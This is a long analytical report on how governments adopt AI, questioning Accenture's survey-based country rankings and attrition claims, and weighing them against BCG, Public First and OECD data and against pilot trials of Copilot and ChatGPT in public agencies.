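Even a perfect record of departures would not show what happens when an agency improves its training or tools. Well-funded agencies may offer good training, good pay and decent managers, and people may stay for the pay. Someone who has already decided to quit may rate everything about the job more harshly, including the tools. A regression can adjust only for differences that the survey recorded, such as age or country. The model found a believable and not very surprising association between rating working conditions highly and being less likely to expect to leave.

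NASCIO and Accenture report a similar result from the global survey. Employees who spent at most 10% of their time on repetitive tasks were three times as satisfied with their roles as those who spent more than 75%. But people with little repetitive work often hold more senior jobs, with better pay and more freedom, so an AI tool that fills in forms may not make a clerk as satisfied as a senior colleague.

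An agency could test a policy's effect by choosing offices at random to receive the new training and tools first, then counting resignations in all its offices over the next year or two. Accenture has published no such trial, but its writers have stated the claim more firmly over time. On the web page for the November paper, Sisto and colleagues dropped the word "expected" and wrote that a stronger workforce experience "can cut attrition from 20.6% to 9.7%". In February, Puri and Lee wrote that agencies that invest in continuous learning and in collaboration between people and AI "see" significantly lower attrition.

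## The country ranking and why the Gulf states come out on top

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Singapore are among the strongest performers on the AI Proactivity Index, Accenture's comparison of the fourteen governments.

### How the index works

The three parts of the index match the joint report's three recommendations. A government with a high score does what Accenture advises, or at least its residents and employees believe it does. The score does not measure whether services have become faster or more accurate.

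Accenture probably calculated the index from its two surveys. Africanews writes that the research "includes" them, so it may also use other data, but neither the press nor the World Governments Summit's listing mentions any. The press and the listing also omit the questions, the weight of each part, the countries' scores and the order of the countries below the leaders. The index seems to be separate from the "AI maturity index" that Sisto and colleagues used in November.

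An index with three parts is usually a weighted average:

index = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*T*

Here *A*, *E* and *T* are the scores for anticipating needs, supporting employees and building trust, and the three weights add up to 1. Suppose one country scores 90, 90 and 60, and another scores 70, 70 and 95. With equal weights, the first country leads by 80 to about 78. If trust counts for half and the others for a quarter each, the second leads by 82.5 to 75. Nobody can check how much the leaders' ranks depend on the weights without knowing the weights and the scores.

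The index is also weak evidence for the advice. Alzaabi writes that the UAE is among the countries where proactive use of AI "translates to impact and resident approval". But if the trust score comes from residents' answers, the index already includes part of that approval. People who find it easy to renew a licence will probably also say they trust the government with AI. High scores and high approval would then occur together even if AI had not improved the service.

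### The figures for single countries

The only national figures reported with this result come from Alzaabi, who says that 85% of UAE residents find services "fully seamless" and that 90% of public employees in the two Gulf states say they are encouraged to use AI, compared with 62% in Japan. The coverage gives no figures for Singapore and no trust figures for any of the three leading countries.

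The 28-point gap between the Gulf states and Japan concerns what managers tell their staff, not how good the services are.

Two mistakes in the coverage overstate the Gulf result or the scope of the ranking. In the headline of Alzaabi's article, "9 in 10 UAE residents" view services as fully seamless, but the figure in the text is 85%. An editor may have rounded up, or confused the figure for residents with the 90% for employees. Business Today wrongly names India, which Accenture did not survey, as an emerging leader. Its article introduces a video interview in which Anglada also talked about India's AI talent and need for data centres, and the writer may have mixed those remarks with the survey results.

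### The case for the ranking

Anglada attributes the UAE's position to "long-term investment and leadership commitment to putting people first". Africanews mentions sustained investment in digital infrastructure, data governance and the workforce. These explanations are sensible because proactive services depend on matching records from several agencies, which is much easier with a single digital identity. Ministries are also more likely to share data when a strong central authority orders them to, and the systems need funding every year.

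Saudi Arabia has most of these conditions. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM reports that the UN's 2024 survey of digital government named political will as a key force behind the country's rise. It also reports that 98% of Saudi government services are available online. MEA Tech Watch's *Saudi Arabia Retains Top Global Ranking in UN Digital Government Services Index* describes a national single sign-on and two widely used government apps, Absher and Tawakkalna.

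The business school INSEAD and the technology company Yango Group studied how the UAE government uses AI. INSEAD's *New research reveals how the UAE is rethinking AI in Government* says the country has moved beyond pilots and treats AI as public infrastructure. Riches's *Digital government ramps up* describes the same top-down approach across the Gulf, and a shift to digital identities. Anglada cited the Ministry of Possibilities, a UAE government unit for experimental projects, which he said "showed how services can be delivered before citizens even ask", but he gave no figures for it.

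Singapore has had a national digital identity, Singpass, for more than twenty years. finews.asia's *Singapore tops global governance index* reports that the country also ranks first of 133 in the Chandler Good Government Index, with the UAE ninth. The Chandler Governance Group, which produces the index, is headquartered in Singapore.

The best outside support for Accenture's result comes from the UN, which ranks 193 member states and the State of Palestine every two years. In the November 2026 edition, South Korea and Denmark came first and second, followed by Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026). The UK and Australia, both lower in the top ten, were the only other countries there from Accenture's survey. The three governments that Accenture singled out were therefore also the UN's three highest-ranked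 among the fourteen countries Accenture surveyed.

| Country | UN rank, 2024 | UN rank, 2026 | Employees encouraged to use AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3rd | 3rd | – |
| Saudi Arabia | 6th | 4th | 90% (with the UAE) |
| UAE | 11th | 5th | 90% (with Saudi Arabia) |
| Japan | 13th | Below 10th | 62% |

The 2024 edition is closer in time to Accenture's survey but agrees with it less. The United Nations' *Denmark, Estonia and Singapore top the 2024 UN E-government ranking* (2024) ranks the UK and Australia ahead of the UAE, and Japan only two places behind it.

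The UN ranking also measures something different from good service. The UN's *E-Government Survey 2024* (2024) defines the score as the simple average of three indices, for online services, telecommunications and human capital. The UAE government's website, u.ae, gives the country's 2024 score as 0.9533, with a perfect 1.0000 for telecommunications and 0.9436 for human capital. Its score for online services must therefore have been 3 × 0.9533 − 1.0000 − 0.9436, or about 0.916, the lowest of the three. Good networks and an educated population each contributed more to the UAE's ranking than its online services did.

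Saudi Arabia does better on this point, since it came first in the world for online services in 2026. But a high UN ranking was one of the Saudi government's targets in Vision 2030, its national development plan. Al-Eqtisadiah's *Saudi Arabia first in the world in digital government services* (2026), an Arabic-language news article, says the country beat the target four years early. A government with such a target has a reason to build the features that UN assessors look for, whether or not residents need them most.

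Saudi Arabia also ranked second of 197 countries in a World Bank index in December 2025, according to the Arab News opinion column *Digital government's global rise signals Vision 2030 success* (2026). The bank relies on governments' own accounts for this kind of comparison, and its *2025 Central Government GovTech Maturity Index Online Survey Guidance Note* explains that officials from each country fill in the questionnaire.

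An index from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, comes closer to Accenture's idea because "proactiveness" is one of its six dimensions. Global Government Forum's *Korea, Australia and Portugal ranked top for digital government* (2026) reports that the UK ranks fourth of 42 countries on the index. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Singapore are not OECD members or candidates, so the index cannot confirm their lead.

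### How people use answer scales

People in different countries use the same survey scale differently. Some populations tend to choose the ends of the scale, some the middle, and some agree with almost any statement. In *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students* (1995), Chen, Lee and Stevenson compared high-school students' answers on seven-point scales. Students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than those in Canada and the United States, and the Americans chose the extremes most often. However, the differences were small and almost never changed how the countries' average scores compared.

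Percentages can make a small difference in average answers look large. Suppose that every employee answers three ("neither agree nor disagree") or four ("agree") on a five-point scale. A country where 90% choose four has an average of 3.90, and one where 62% do has an average of 3.62. A newspaper would then report a difference of about a quarter of a point as a gap of 28 percentage points. A mild Japanese preference for the middle of the scale could explain much of the gap.

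Japanese respondents also seem reluctant to give any opinion on government. The *Online Appendix for On the Measurement of Preference Falsification using Nonresponse Rates* compares how often people skip questions about their government with how often they skip harmless ones. The gap was 8.6 percentage points in Japan in 2010 and practically zero in Singapore in 2012. Since Japan is a free democracy, fear is an unlikely reason. If Accenture counted "don't know" as anything other than agreement, this habit alone would lower Japan's figures.

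### Criticism that people keep to themselves

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are monarchies where people have gone to prison for criticising the government. Singapore holds elections but restricts speech and protest. Al-Fanar Media reported that in a 2018 survey, 62% of Saudi and 61% of Emirati internet users were concerned about the government monitoring their online activity. Some of them might hesitate to complain about the state in an online questionnaire, even if the company running it promised confidentiality.

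A list experiment can estimate how many people hide their views. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, and the second sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, not which ones, so no single answer reveals what a person thinks of the government. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 70% of people agree with the sensitive statement. If 90% say yes when asked directly, about 20% are giving an answer they don't believe.

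*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* reports four such experiments from a web survey in China. Support for the regime was 16 to 22 percentage points higher when people answered directly than in the list experiments. In Russia, however, Frye and colleagues used the method in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017) and concluded that the president's high ratings were mostly sincere.

If 16 to 22 points of the UAE's 85% also came from insincere answers, the true figure would be between 63% and 69%. That correction is probably too large, because calling a visa application confusing is much safer than criticising a ruler. Even the corrected figure would be well above the 41% of residents across all fourteen countries who find government processes intuitive, although the two questions differ. Self-censorship could therefore shrink the UAE's lead considerably without removing it.

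Frightened people may give the approved answer instead of skipping a question, so low rates of skipped questions do not prove that people are being honest. The online appendix cites a survey from 2019 and 2020 in which roughly 90% of Saudi respondents were positive about the country's political situation and only 9% gave no answer. On establishing ties with Israel, about which the Saudi leadership was then sending mixed signals, 29% gave no answer. Many may have had no opinion on foreign policy, but the pattern also fits people who answer readily only when they know which answer is safe.

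Public employees in the Gulf have a further reason to answer cautiously, because the government they are asked about is also their employer. Employees who know that the leadership wants everyone to use AI may feel they have to say yes when asked whether they are encouraged to use it. That answer may also be true, since a leadership that wants this would encourage its staff.

### Migrant workers

Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten people in the UAE and about four in ten in Saudi Arabia. They include bankers and engineers, but also millions of construction workers, drivers, cleaners and domestic workers. An online panel reaches the professionals far more easily than the labourers, particularly if the questionnaire is only in Arabic and English. Accenture surveyed only people who deal regularly with government, which would exclude still more labourers, because their employers usually handle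 permits and visas for them.

Including the people missing from the survey could noticeably change the result. If the survey represented two thirds of UAE residents, 85% of whom found services seamless, and only 55% of the remaining third agreed, the overall figure would be 75%. The 55% is an assumption, and migrant workers might be more satisfied than the professionals, especially if they compare the UAE's services with those at home. Accenture could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the nationality, income and survey language of its respondents in each country.

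Accenture builds its index from opinions, so the index will have all three problems no matter how its parts are weighted. The same is true of Public First's index, which also relies on what public servants say.

### Measures that depend less on opinion

Accenture could correct for some of this by asking people in every country to rate the same invented case, such as a parent who waits three weeks for a benefit, and using the answers to adjust for how generously each population gives ratings. It could also compare each country with its own past results. Singapore and Japan were in the 2022 survey, and a stable habit of choosing the middle of the scale would largely cancel out between the two years. The two Gulf states were not in that survey, so Accenture can't make this comparison for them until it runs the survey again.

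Agencies' own records would be better still. For a child benefit, four figures would be especially useful:

- The completion rate is the share of parents who start an online claim and finish it. Sisto and colleagues recommend that agencies track it.
- Processing time runs from the birth or the claim to the first payment. The slowest tenth of cases should appear beside the typical one.
- The error rate is the share of payments that turn out to be wrong when an auditor checks a random sample.
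- Take-up is the share of entitled families who receive the benefit, including those who never applied.

Fear and answering habits do not affect these figures, and agencies can include migrant workers wherever their records cover them. Take-up is the most useful of the four for testing proactive services, because people don't have to complete a claim to receive them. But agencies can manipulate records too. An office can raise its completion rate by turning people away before they start the form, or shorten its processing time by starting the clock only when the file is complete. Countries would need common definitions and outside auditors before anyone could rank them fairly.

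Saudi Arabia already collects a great deal of information about its services. Its Digital Government Authority scored 59 platforms in 2026 on user satisfaction, user experience, complaints handling and technology, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Saudi government digital services reach 87.06% maturity score in 2026*. More than 805,500 people answered its survey, up from 374,000 a year earlier, and the overall score rose from 86.71% to 87.06%. However, a larger survey does not make it easier to count people who are afraid to answer frankly or who are missing from it. If the authority published its complaint records separately, with the time taken to resolve each case, they would be a better test of whether Saudi services deserve their place in Accenture's ranking.

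## What other surveys and official counts show

Accenture based its case for the experience paradox on its own surveys, but three other organisations have collected relevant evidence. Accenture's competitor BCG asked the public about online government services, the research company Public First asked public employees about AI, and the OECD asked governments how they use it.

### BCG's survey of the public

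BCG has surveyed people about online government services every two years since 2012. In the latest edition, BCG (2026) questioned 48,500 people in 44 countries. *Citizens Are Open to Public AI Services. Governments Must Seize the Opportunity* (Carrasco, Littig and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers with those from 2016. It includes only countries surveyed in both years, so new countries can't have shifted the trend, whereas the Gulf states may have shifted Accenture's.

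| Measure | 2016 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average use of 30 online government services | 23% | 38% | +15 |
| Respondents who use online services at least weekly | 40% | 42% | +2 |
| Respondents who had no problem using an online service | 40% | 35% | −5 |
| Net satisfaction with online services | 79 | 66 | −13 |
| Net rating of government's online services as better than private companies' | 11 | 33 | +22 |

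These results are stronger support than Accenture's own data for the claim that satisfaction lags. People do more of their government business online than they did ten years ago, but they are less satisfied with it and have problems more often.

They provide much less evidence about AI. BCG's survey defines adoption as residents' use of online services, such as filing a tax return, not agencies' use of AI. Governments also couldn't use generative AI for most of the decade. Carrasco and colleagues report that satisfaction fell by 4.5 points across all 44 countries in the last two years of the decade, when AI was spreading through government offices. But average use of online services also fell in those years, by 5.3 points, after rising earlier in the decade.

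BCG surveyed self-described regular internet users online. Carrasco and colleagues call the results representative of the general population, which is doubtful in countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh, where many people rarely go online. They also write that the survey covers 88% of OECD countries, but their list includes 22 of the 38 members, or 58%. The 88% is probably those countries' share of the OECD's population.

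The mix of regular internet users has also changed since 2016. Many who came online later are older or poorer and may find long forms harder to complete. People also do more difficult things online, so someone who looked up an office's opening hours in 2016 may now be claiming a benefit. Both changes could lower satisfaction and produce more problems even if no single service got worse. Carrasco and colleagues partly agree, since they blame the decline on more sophisticated services with "more moving parts that can break down".

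### Why BCG and Accenture found different trends

Accenture reported a 15-point rise in good ratings between 2022 and 2025, while BCG reported a 13-point fall in net satisfaction between 2016 and 2026. Both could be right, because they cover different periods and use different measures.

The surveys cover different periods, so satisfaction may have dropped before 2022 and partly recovered afterwards. BCG also ran its survey in 2022, and its results for that year would help show whether this happened. The countries differ too. BCG included many poorer ones, but it surveyed twelve of Accenture's fourteen (all except Belgium and Luxembourg) and could compare the trend in those twelve alone.

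The two companies also calculate their scores differently. Accenture gives the share of residents with a good opinion, while BCG gives a net score, which is the share of satisfied people minus the share of dissatisfied people. If 85% of people are satisfied and 6% are dissatisfied, the net score is 79. If 6.5% of people then move from satisfied to dissatisfied, the shares become 78.5% and 12.5%, and the net score falls by 13 points to 66, twice the fall in the share of satisfied people.

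A net score of 66 means that between 66% and 83% of respondents were satisfied. Even after the fall, BCG's respondents seem happier than Accenture's, 59% of whom called their digital experiences mostly or always good. The different wording of the questions may explain this, because a person can be satisfied with a service that is good only some of the time.

BCG's figures deserve more weight on the long-term trend because BCG kept the countries the same and Accenture did not. Neither company has published a clean comparison for the three years that Accenture covers.

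### Satisfaction and the pace of AI

Carrasco and colleagues also found that satisfaction is lower in countries where more people think their government adopts AI too slowly. They found no such link with the share of people who think it moves too fast. They conclude that governments currently have more to lose by acting slowly than by being too ambitious.

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. People who wait months for a permit are likely to call their government slow at everything, including AI. Bad service would then cause both the dissatisfaction and the complaint about AI, and buying more AI would help only if it sped up permits. BCG also has an interest in the conclusion because it advises governments on digital services and AI.

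Like Accenture, BCG tells governments to redesign a broken service with AI as part of the new design, instead of adding AI to the old one. BCG's survey doesn't test that advice. Carrasco and colleagues report that the best-performing services have a 15-point advantage in satisfaction, and they recommend clearer steps and fewer errors. An agency could often make steps clearer and reduce errors by fixing its existing form.

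### Rising expectations as an explanation

Satisfaction can fall while a service improves, if people come to expect more. Researchers call this idea expectation-disconfirmation theory. It holds that people judge a service by comparing it with what they expected. A simple version is:

satisfaction = *a* + *bP* + *c*(*P* − *E*)

Here *P* is how well the service performs, *E* is what the person expected, and *b* and *c* are positive weights for performance and for the comparison between the two. If performance improves by one point while expectations rise by two, satisfaction changes by *b* − *c*, so it falls whenever the comparison matters more than performance.

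Parents who expect to wait six weeks for a child benefit will be pleased when it arrives after four. Ten years later, parents who can open a bank account in minutes may expect the benefit within days, and they will be annoyed if it takes two weeks, even though that is half the earlier wait.

Van Ryzin (2013), in *An Experimental Test of the Expectancy-Disconfirmation Theory of Citizen Satisfaction*, tested the theory on street cleaning. Ordinary surveys are a poor test because people who are unhappy with a service may misremember what they expected. Van Ryzin instead set expectations by randomly giving members of a national online panel a statement in which a fictional official promised either a lot or a little. He then randomly showed them photographs of cleaner or dirtier streets, taken from New York City's system for scoring cleanliness. The ratings fitted the theory's main predictions.

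Other researchers later published four replications, three of which reproduced the findings. The other suggested that a statement about what to expect may also lead people to reinterpret a service they have already experienced. An official's promises could therefore affect ratings in more than one way.

If the theory is right, an experience paradox could arise even where agencies use AI well. Expectations may have risen for reasons outside government, and agencies may have raised them further by announcing how much AI would improve things. Redesign would not prevent this. Parents who receive a child benefit without applying may be delighted the first time, but by the second child they will probably take it for granted.

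BCG's results offer mixed support. Nearly three quarters of its respondents expect government's online services to match those of companies such as Google and Amazon, or the best banks and airlines. But the net share who rate government's services above private ones tripled over the decade. That share should have gone down if government had fallen behind a standard set by companies. People may have become harder to please online in general.

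Rising expectations also don't fully explain the drop in problem-free use from 40% to 35%. People may have started to count small annoyances as problems, but some services may work less well than before. BCG could tell these explanations apart by asking people what they expect before they use a service, then recording whether they completed their task, how long it took and how they rated it.

### Public First's survey of employees

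Public First produced its Public Sector AI Adoption Index for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington. Google, which sells AI and cloud computing to governments, sponsored the index. Public First recommends that governments give staff quick access to AI tools, use cloud computing to get past legacy systems and work with technology companies on training.

Public First's respondents had different jobs from Accenture's respondents. According to Public First's *Methodology*, only 13% of the 3,335 public employees were frontline workers, or about 430 people across ten countries. Office or operational staff made up 42%, managers or supervisors 29% and senior leaders 11%. More than half worked for local or regional government. Public First recruited about 300 people per country from opt-in online panels and questioned them between 15 November and 5 December 2025, about seven months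 after Accenture's survey.

It found that 74% of these employees use AI but only 18% think their government uses it very effectively. The first figure supports Accenture's findings on adoption and suggests that use grew quickly during 2025. In the United States, 76% of public employees used AI in their private lives and 72% of those also used it at work, so at least 55% of all American respondents used it at work. In the spring, 28% of the American frontline staff in Accenture's survey had used AI tools several times a week. The two surveys asked different questions of people in different jobs, so growth explains only part of the gap.

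The 18% is weak evidence of poor results. It would exclude employees who think the government uses AI "fairly" effectively. Respondents were also judging government as a whole, and a clerk in a town hall may know little about how the tax authority uses AI. The 74% refers to employees' own use of AI, so the gap between the two numbers doesn't show that 56% of employees use AI without benefit.

### How the index works

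Public First explains how it calculates its index, which Accenture has not done for its AI Proactivity Index. It groups its questions under five headings:

- Enthusiasm covers whether employees feel positive about AI at work.
- Empowerment covers permission, leadership support and clear rules.
- Enablement covers access to tools and technical support.
- Embedding covers how far an organisation has built AI into its daily work and systems.
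- Education covers training, knowledge and confidence.

Public First converts each answer to a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for better conditions, and reverses the questions about barriers. It averages each person's answers under each heading. The person's index score is then:

index = 100 × (enthusiasm + empowerment + enablement + embedding + education) / 5

An employee with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 gets an index of 50. A country's score is the average for its respondents.

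The five headings count equally, so optimism counts as much as having a tool to use. Public First places Singapore, Saudi Arabia and India in its top group. India scores 71 for enthusiasm, although Public First writes that the country's systems and their integration lag behind. The UK, the United States, South Africa and Brazil are in the middle group, and Germany, France and Japan are in the most cautious group.

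Two of the three countries that Accenture singled out, Singapore and Saudi Arabia, also lead Public First's index. Public First didn't survey the third, the UAE. This is only modest confirmation, since employees' caution about criticising their government could affect both surveys. The index measures working conditions, so a country could score 100 without paying benefits any faster.

Some of the results bear on Accenture's explanations. Among employees whose organisations have embedded AI well but who have little enthusiasm for it, 39% have never used an AI tool, so an agency can evidently install AI without getting its staff to use it. Legacy systems are a problem even in Saudi Arabia, which scores 60 for embedding. There, 29% of employees cite difficulty fitting AI into existing systems.

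Public First's summary misstates its most striking finding. It says that 91% of public servants feel confident using AI in "countries" with clear guidance, and Castro repeats this. Further down, Public First gives the 91% for workplaces with high empowerment, compared with 45% for those with low empowerment. The country version is also hard to believe because the figure for Singapore, which stands out on empowerment, is 85%. The workplace comparison is partly circular, since Public First measures empowerment by asking employees whether they feel confident that their use of AI is allowed, and those who do are bound to feel more confident using it.

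### What governments told the OECD

The OECD published its first Digital Government Outlook in June 2026, as Global Government Forum's *OECD warns 'institutional incoherence' is undermining members' digital ambitions* (2026) reported. The chapter on AI, the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), tallies the practices that 36 of the 38 member countries report. The United States and Germany, the largest economies in the OECD and in Europe, did not take part.

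| What governments report | Countries out of 36 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI in internal processes | 31 | 86% |
| Use AI in public services | 27 | 75% |
| Offer some training in AI skills | 32 | 89% |
| Offer training in using AI for services | 13 | 36% |
| Involve service users in work on AI | 15 | 42% |
| Have a way for the public to give feedback or complain | 8 | 22% |
| Have studied the impact of AI use cases | 10 | 28% |

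The counts support Accenture's claim that adoption is high and rising. In 2023, 23 of 33 countries used AI internally and 22 used it in public services. The OECD's country tables show that these numbers had risen to 28 and 25 in the same 33 countries by the 2025 edition. But a country with a single chatbot counts as using AI, so the 75% figure doesn't measure how many services use AI or how many residents encounter it.

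The training figures are similar. A country with one online course counts towards the 89%, so that figure is consistent with Accenture's finding that only 35% of agencies train their workforce for AI. The drop from 32 countries to 13 is more informative because it shows that most governments teach staff how to use AI tools, but far fewer teach them how to use AI in designing or delivering a service.

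Accenture says that improvement is rare, while the OECD finds that many governments haven't checked for it. Half of the countries say they base decisions to adopt AI on evidence of possible savings or efficiency, yet only 28% report studying the impact of any AI use case. Those studies include forecasts made before a system was introduced, so even fewer countries can have measured the actual results.

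The OECD's summary describes the 28% as the share of countries with "any" impact measurement of AI use cases, but more countries than that appear in its country table. The table lists nine countries for studies of a specific use case, and others for studies of a sector, of the whole government or of the effects on society. Altogether, 20 of the 36 countries appear under at least one of these headings, so the 28% does not mean that the other 26 governments have measured nothing.

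### How reliable the official answers are

OECD's *Digital governments at a turning point* (2026) is based on a questionnaire that senior digital officials, chosen by their governments, filled in during the first half of 2025. It covered policies in place during 2023 and 2024. OECD staff checked the answers against supporting evidence and asked about contradictions, and each government then approved the final data. This is more careful than an online opinion survey, but officials have a reason to describe their own work favourably, and the results were about 18 months old when the OECD published them.

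Mistakes can also make a government look worse than it is. Sweden reported using AI in public services in 2023 but not in 2025. Yet the OECD's separate review of government AI describes BÄR, a tool that Sweden's employment service uses to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work and decide what support to offer. Mexico and Slovenia also switched from yes to no. Some governments may have ended a project, but an answer could also change because a different official filled in the form.

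Of the three organisations, the OECD comes closest to Accenture's explanation. It says that public services are still too reactive, so people have to know what to ask for and where to apply. It also warns that AI may produce only "narrow efficiency gains" where governments lack reliable data and clear responsibility. Even so, its average score for proactiveness rose from 0.57 to 0.67 out of 1 between 2023 and 2025.

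The OECD mostly blames poor coordination within governments. It finds that most governments already have the strategies and many of the shared systems they need, but these don't work together. Agencies hold data they cannot share, build common systems that other agencies don't use, and approve projects without checking the results. Only a quarter of countries compare the costs and benefits of digital projects after completing them. An agency with these problems would struggle to redesign a service, which makes Accenture's advice harder to follow.

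The examples in the AI chapter also show that faster work can matter a great deal. Brazil's Alice system looks for signs of fraud and error in public purchasing, and the OECD reports that it helped cut audit processing from 400 days to eight. Officials can then stop a bad contract that they would probably have paid for by the end of a 400-day audit.

### What 200 government uses of AI aim at

Governments seem to use generative AI mostly to help staff with work they already do. The OECD found that 20 of 36 countries use it to support public servants, for instance with drafting and searching. Thirteen use it to support the design and delivery of services, most often at an early stage such as user research or prototyping.

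In 2025 the OECD looked more closely at what governments want from AI of all kinds. For *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, its staff found 200 examples from eleven areas of government, including tax, justice and public services, through desk research, meetings with officials and existing collections. Governments are more likely to report projects they are proud of, and the OECD warns against generalising from the sample.

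About six in ten of the examples aim to automate, streamline or tailor a process or service. The more specific aims include the following, and one project can have several:

| Aim | Share of the 200 examples |
|---|---|
| Make analytical work more productive | 31% |
| Detect improper transactions and risks to integrity | 25% |
| Improve decisions and understanding of current conditions | 18% |
| Tailor services to people's needs | 15% |
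| Forecast future conditions | 15% |
| Automate routine tasks | 9% |
| Open opportunities for people and organisations outside government | 4% |

Making analysts more productive is twice as common an aim as tailoring services to users. That fits Accenture's view that governments focus on their own operations. The low figure for routine tasks fits it less well, because an agency that used AI mainly to speed up old paperwork would presumably name that as its aim.

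The categories also mix projects that speed up existing work with projects that redesign it. Under routine tasks, the OECD lists Prometea, which public prosecutors in Buenos Aires use to draft legal documents in ten minutes instead of an hour. The case then goes through the same steps as before. The same category includes a Brazilian project that groups similar tax appeals and gives them to the same officers, which is a modest redesign because it changes who does the work. Under forecasting, the OECD lists a Belgian system that predicts where ice will form on winter roads so that crews can treat them before anyone reports a problem.

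To test Anglada's claim that governments often just speed up old processes, the OECD could record whether a step in each of its 200 examples disappeared, moved to someone else or stayed the same.

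## Trials of AI assistants in public offices and why saved minutes may not shorten a wait

Several governments have given their employees AI assistants without changing anything else about the work. Because only the tools changed, these trials are a more direct test than an opinion survey of whether AI speeds up existing work. The largest trial took place in the UK.

### The British Copilot trials

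Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It drafts text, summarises documents and meetings, and searches an organisation's files. Twelve UK government organisations gave it to 20,000 employees from October to December 2024. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year, and 82% did not want to go back to working without it.

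The 26 minutes comes from users' own estimates. They chose a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to more than an hour, and analysts took the middle of each band. The trial had no comparison group, and only 7,115 people, 36% of licence holders, answered. If the other licence holders saved no time, the average across all of them would fall to about 9 minutes. That is probably too low, since around 80% of licence holders were using Copilot, according to usage records.

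Two of the twelve organisations published their own evaluations. The more ambitious is *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), from the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and runs the country's job centres. The department gave Copilot licences to 3,549 people between October 2024 and March 2025, then compared the survey answers of 1,716 users with those of 2,535 similar employees who had no licence. After using regression to allow for grade, age, type of job and interest in AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. Users also rated the quality of their own work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale.

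The comparison group is an improvement, but the 19-minute saving is hard to interpret. The unadjusted difference was 10 minutes, and it stayed between 10 and 12 until the analysts adjusted for interest in AI, which raised it to 19. They argue that enthusiasts would spend longer than others on these tasks without Copilot, so an unadjusted comparison understates the saving. But the department asked about interest in AI after people had used Copilot for months, which may have changed their answers.

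The figure also seems to be an average per task, not a total. The analysts estimated savings for eight tasks, from 9 minutes a day for summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information. Those estimates average 19 minutes and add up to 155. A total saving of more than two and a half hours a day is not believable, and only 30% of users reported saving more than an hour when the department asked them directly. The comparison is decent evidence that Copilot saved some time, but not of how much.

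The Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 Copilot licences and gave about 30% to randomly chosen staff and the rest to volunteers. In the department's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 people spent one week keeping a diary of every task they used Copilot for, noting how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The evaluators counted the time as lost if someone threw away what Copilot produced or did a task only because Copilot was there.

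The correction cut the average saving on a brainstorming task from 2.1 hours to half an hour, and on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6. Copilot still saved 1.3 hours on drafting a document. After the correction, scheduling a meeting took 0.6 hours longer with Copilot than without, and generating an image took half an hour longer.

The department also watched six Copilot users and five non-users do set tasks.

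| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with, out of 5 | Accuracy without, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, one slow reader or one Excel expert could account for any of these gaps. Still, the results suggest the benefit depends heavily on the task. Copilot users finished their slides in a little over half the time, but the slides were much less accurate, so a colleague would have had to correct them.

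### American and Australian pilots

The highest estimate comes from Pennsylvania, where 175 employees of 14 state agencies used ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot, for a year. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (2025) reported that the employees saved 95 minutes a day. Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania governor says AI has ‘real promise’* (2025) adds that the figure came from exit surveys, and that participants used ChatGPT for about 35 minutes a day.

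The Pennsylvania estimate is probably much too high. Together, the numbers above imply that work which used to take 130 minutes, more than a quarter of an eight-hour day, now took 35. That is possible for someone who summarises long reports, but the most common use was drafting emails and other writing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In the small British test, Copilot users wrote emails only 13 seconds faster than other staff.

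Other pilots also relied on participants' own estimates of the time they saved. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer's Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports savings of 30 to 60 minutes a day or more. Programmers in the British public sector reported saving 56 minutes a day with AI coding assistants, according to the UK government's *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025). Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lists reliance on such estimates among the limitations of the Australian government's Copilot trial. Agencies in that trial also started at different times and used different versions of the product.

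Governments are adopting AI assistants without waiting for better measurements. In February 2026, Massachusetts officials announced that they would offer ChatGPT to all 40,000 employees of the state's executive branch.

### Randomised trials with caseworkers

The most useful trial for judging these estimates took place at Colorado's unemployment insurance agency. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with eight adjudicators, the officials who decide whether a person who has lost or left a job qualifies for benefits. When a worker and a former employer give different accounts, the adjudicator writes follow-up questions to one or both. The researchers built an AI tool that suggested topics and drafted the questions.

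The adjudicators worked on real past claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, with the starting condition chosen at random. The software recorded how long they took. Members of the agency's quality team then compared pairs of questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

Across 788 drafts, the tool saved an average of 4 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The quality team found no clear difference in quality either. Adjudicators with the tool asked slightly more questions, an average of 4.3 compared with 3.8. The tool helped them finish simple claims sooner, but on difficult claims they spent the time saved editing the draft.

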